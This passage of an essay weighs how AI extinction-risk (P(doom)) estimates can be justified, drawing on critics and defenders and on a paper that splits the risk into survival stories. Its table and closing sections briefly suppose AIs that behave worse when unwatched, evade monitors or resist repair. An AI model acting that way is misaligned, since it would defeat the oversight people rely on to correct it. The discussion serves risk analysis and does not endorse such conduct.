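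Forecasts about AI avoid most of this dispute. Anna and Ben were both alive when they gave their estimates and could both have died before 2030, so their survival to that date favours Ben's estimate by the full 1.9 to 1. But it would be a mistake to count this sort of survival repeatedly as if the surviving scorecards were a fair sample.

### Where an estimate could come from

If survival is such a weak test of a moderate estimate, we need to know what supports the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic.

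One way to estimate a probability is by induction from similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, called a reference class. The choice of class affects the answer, but perhaps by only about 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths that AI has caused so far. There have been too few to establish a trend, and a trend would describe current technology rather than the technology people fear.

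Researchers can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't give a probability that people would lose control.

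That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard subjective estimates without data or theory as guesses, and point to how much they vary. In the persuasion tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation anybody might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

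Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics or companies forecasting extinction, but they think a government needs a justification that citizens can examine before it restricts what those citizens do. Numbers can also give officials a false sense of agreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic.

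The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a broader charge, that a P(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind. It contrasts these estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his calculation and correct him. A P(doom) of 30% is compatible with both survival and catastrophe, so the essay questions whether anything could show that the figure was wrong. It adds that no observation could settle a disagreement between someone at 95% and someone at 50%.

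That last example is a poor one because, if both people named the same date, survival past it would favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. The objection is right about estimates with no date and nearly right about small ones. The Cosmos Institute has a stronger argument, taken from the philosopher Alan Hájek, that choosing a reference class is a problem for personal estimates too. Someone who thinks of AI as a new technology that might go wrong will start from a different figure than someone who thinks of it as a new kind of intelligence, and probability theory doesn't determine which description to use.

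### What a probability for a single event means

Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. He argues that everyone lets experts call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", but that word could describe a 5% or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act differently depending on which it was. A number is clearer and doesn't have to claim more knowledge. Someone should give heads a 50% chance whether he knows a coin is fair or knows only that it is biased in an unknown direction, so we have to ask him separately how much evidence he has.

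Alexander's other argument is that forecasters' probabilities are useful in practice. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who needed to know whether a president would be impeached would do better with the team's figure than with a random one. If a philosopher insists that the figure isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

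P(doom) has meaning, contrary to what some critics charge, because an estimate of 20% commits its holder to 80% for all other outcomes combined, to certain odds in a bet that could pay out, and to changing the figure by a definite amount when evidence arrives. Those commitments don't show that the estimate is any good. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that were eventually settled. That record gives an oil trader reason to trust its forecasts on similar questions, but no equivalent reason to trust its figure for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about one-off events in general, but object that estimates of this particular event lack support.

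In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a direct reply to them, Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities as one tool among several for making policy. Stating forecasts as probabilities lets people track who is consistently right about AI progress, which they can't do with phrases like "a serious risk". This is a good reason for experts to publish numbers, but a weaker one for a minister to treat a published P(doom) like the estimated chance of a flood.

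Alexander's estimates suggest that such probabilities are rough. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% in 2023 and later at 20%. In *My AI Opinions*, he explains that he rounds to 20% from figures a few points higher or lower, and admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

### Whether deep uncertainty is a reason for calm

In 2023, Alexander and Cowen disagreed about people who decline to give a probability of catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when they were first used, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warned that it is much easier to imagine destruction than a complicated new world that works, so people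 who keep thinking about the future of AI will tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, and few people would find that reassuring. We also couldn't reassure ourselves by listing a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which was killing everyone, and giving each a 1% chance. We could make the danger look as small as we liked by adding more harmless possibilities to the list.

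The same objection applies to Alexander's own rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI could not give 50% each to extinction, universal wealth and no great change, because the three would add up to 150%. The figure depends on how that person divides up the possibilities, so complete ignorance doesn't favour Alexander's number any more than Cowen's. Alexander partly accepts this, since he says people object to 50% because they know a good deal, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

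If Cowen is right that the future is very hard to foresee, his argument counts equally against being 95% sure of doom and being 99.9% sure of safety. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

Another of Cowen's arguments doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. Asked whether he would board a plane that might not land safely, he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, he says, and a country that turns down AI will face upheaval without its benefits, which may include help against other dangers. Cowen is right to compare the two courses, because a risk matters for a decision only in relation to the alternatives. But the comparison requires him to judge how dangerous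 each course is, and he has said that nobody can foresee such things.

### Failed prophecies and the burden of proof

Many people argue that predictions of the world's imminent end have always been wrong, so this one probably is too. *Memetic Judo #1*, a reply written for people worried about AI, concedes that the argument is a valid induction but considers it weak. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument about technology. It argues that so many people have expected so many different technologies to destroy civilisation, and the ideas have spread in such similar ways, that they probably have a common cause. If people would expect an apocalypse whether or not one was coming, the popularity of the expectation is poor evidence that one is coming. Palladium accepts that the reasons behind each prediction still need an answer.

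The record has a selection problem, since no prophecy of extinction that came true could appear in it. It is still informative, for the same reason that the prisoner's survival is. If a hundred independent prophecies had each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000. We can therefore be confident that such prophecies had, on average, much less than a 10% chance of coming true.

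It is harder to decide whether warnings about AI belong with them. In the discussion of *The AI Messiah*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, its author defined the relevant class as claims that a godlike being may arrive soon, bringing heaven on earth if we prepare properly and destruction if we don't. A reader suggested comparing AI warnings to those a physicist might have given about atomic weapons in 1942, a doctor about a pandemic in January 2020, or a scout telling the Aztecs in 1519 that strangers had landed on the coast. The strangers destroyed the Aztec empire, even though the Aztecs had good reason to distrust their priests' prophecies.

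Barnett's version uses past technologies instead of past prophecies. Its advantage is that people built these technologies and lived with them, usually correcting the faults as they went. Alexander's reply to Cowen shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his account a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. (This simplifies the history, since several human species coexisted for long periods.) People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Barnett's class is a reasonable starting point for AI as a product that companies test and repair. It is less suitable for an AI that could resist repair, and whether anyone will build one is part of the dispute.

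Pessimists with moderate estimates often reply that they need much less evidence than Yudkowsky does. Like Barnett, a critic on LessWrong demanded novel predictions from anyone who is 99% sure of doom. A defender agreed that anyone who claims 90% has a burden of proof, but said that most people who want to slow AI down claim only that the risk is at least 5%, or that nobody knows what it is. He thought the burden then fell on anyone who claimed to know that the risk was lower.

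Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of success on the next try after n failures and no successes is 1 / (n + 2). After a hundred harmless inventions, this gives about a 1% chance that the next one is deadly, or odds of 1 to 99. Raising the estimate to 5% takes evidence about 5 times as likely if AI is deadly as if it isn't, and raising it to 90% takes evidence 891 times as likely. A few plausible considerations could justify 5%, such as that AI is the only invention meant to outthink its inventors, but 90% would need something close to an established theory.

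But the 5% claim depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at one in a million, because he compares AI with a much larger class of harmless things, would need evidence more than 50,000 times as likely if AI is deadly as if it isn't before he reached 5%. The defender's argument therefore assumes that a person who knows very little should start at around 1% or higher, which is what the reference class dispute is about.

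Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the burden of proof on anyone who asks the government to restrict other people's freedom, so they discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, not why they might underestimate it. One reader objected that uncertainty applies to their position too, since they claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. That claim needs evidence as much as the pessimists' claim does.

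They are right, though, that even a small probability needs scrutiny. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any precaution if we take the figure at face value. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is supposed to make belief rational because the reward is infinite. We should rely less on an estimate in this kind of calculation if it can be made with little support.

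There is also a danger that no evidence would change the 5% claim. Survival is only weak evidence against it, and someone who holds it because nobody knows the risk can keep repeating it for as long as that is true. Conservation of expected evidence offers a check. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that research over the next five years will raise his estimate to 23%, he must expect it to fall to 3% otherwise, because 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. He should be able to say which results would raise it and which would lower it. If no result could lower his estimate to 3%, it doesn't come from ignorance, because research can reduce ignorance.

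### Splitting the claim into steps

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to find such results. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must fail. They identify four main ways this could happen and argue that optimists should say which they are relying on. A story about how people survive may turn out to be as speculative as stories about AI destroying the world always sound.

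| Survival story | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues | An observation that would make the story less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Abilities have grown with investment, and AI may help to improve itself | AIs carry out long research projects without human help |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Every country and company gains by continuing while others stop | Governments fail to agree even after a serious accident |
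| Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that lead them to spare us | AIs and people will compete for resources, and people will try to control AIs | AIs behave worse as they become more capable and think nobody is watching |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards must be | Monitors miss sabotage that researchers have planted |

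The observations in the last column are illustrations and don't come from the paper. Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. To estimate its probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of holding gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Giving each story 10% yields about 66%, and giving each 90% yields 0.01%. The highest of these estimates is 6,561 times the lowest, although the chances given to each story differ only ninefold.

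Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower figure requires great confidence in some of the survival stories. If there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge, alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of saving us to keep the total risk at or below 5%. Their definition of "destruction" covers a few thousand years and includes a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, so their estimate isn't comparable to a forecast of extinction by 2100.

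The argument for 5% also depends on how the question is divided, and splitting a claim into steps doesn't by itself produce a reliable total. A person who gives even odds to every premise or story gets 25% from the original two premises, 6.25% from the four stories and about 3% if a fifth story is added. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting essay contest, Bates uses the same method but allows for great uncertainty about the probability of each step. Bates gets a best estimate of about 1.6% and finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

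The paper's breakdown of P(doom) into steps is useful because public evidence can count against some of the estimates. One of its imaginary forecasters gives technical plateau a 10% chance, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, so her P(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If research convinced her that alignment had an 80% chance, her P(doom) would fall to 8.6%. If instead tests showed that monitors often miss sabotage and she halved her figure for oversight, it would rise to 28.8%. The optimist gives all four a 90% chance. If progress in AI forced him to lower technical plateau to 10%, his P(doom) would rise ninefold, but only to about one in a thousand.

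The steps can also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful AI gets past the system ten years later. An accident could make oversight look less reliable but a ban more likely. If the imaginary forecaster responded to an accident by lowering her probability that oversight would work from 40% to 30% and raising her probability of a cultural plateau from 20% to 40%, her P(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 18.9%. Anyone who looked only at her total would think the accident had reassured her. Her separate figures would show which beliefs had changed, and a critic could dispute each change.

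In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a similar breakdown with dates. He estimates a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates a 50% chance that, before AIs become too powerful to stop, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten the public as much as the 11 September attacks did, and a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in the same period. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity.

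Because Alexander gives several figures, readers can see a difficulty that 20% alone would have hidden. A 40% chance of a pause seems to imply that he should lower his P(doom) to 12%. He declines, arguing that a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer and would mostly postpone the danger. Readers can dispute either point. His 20% also leaves out some of what he fears, because he gives a 30% chance that if AIs don't eliminate humanity, something else will permanently limit its future, such as a dictatorship that controls the AIs.

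Steps must be carefully defined before anyone can check them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support forecasting AI milestones, cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Although an easier test is more likely to give a clear answer, its result is less likely to be relevant to catastrophe.

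Alignment and oversight are the hardest stories to check, because they concern AIs more powerful than any that researchers can safely study. The more likely a test result on a weaker AI is to carry over to these stronger ones, the more it should move the estimate. If the imaginary forecaster thinks there is an even chance that good results on alignment will carry over, she should raise her probability for the alignment story from 50% to 65% instead of 80%, and her P(doom) falls to about 15%. A pessimist who thinks nothing carries over can keep his figure for alignment, but then he can't cite the misbehaviour of today's AIs to support it.
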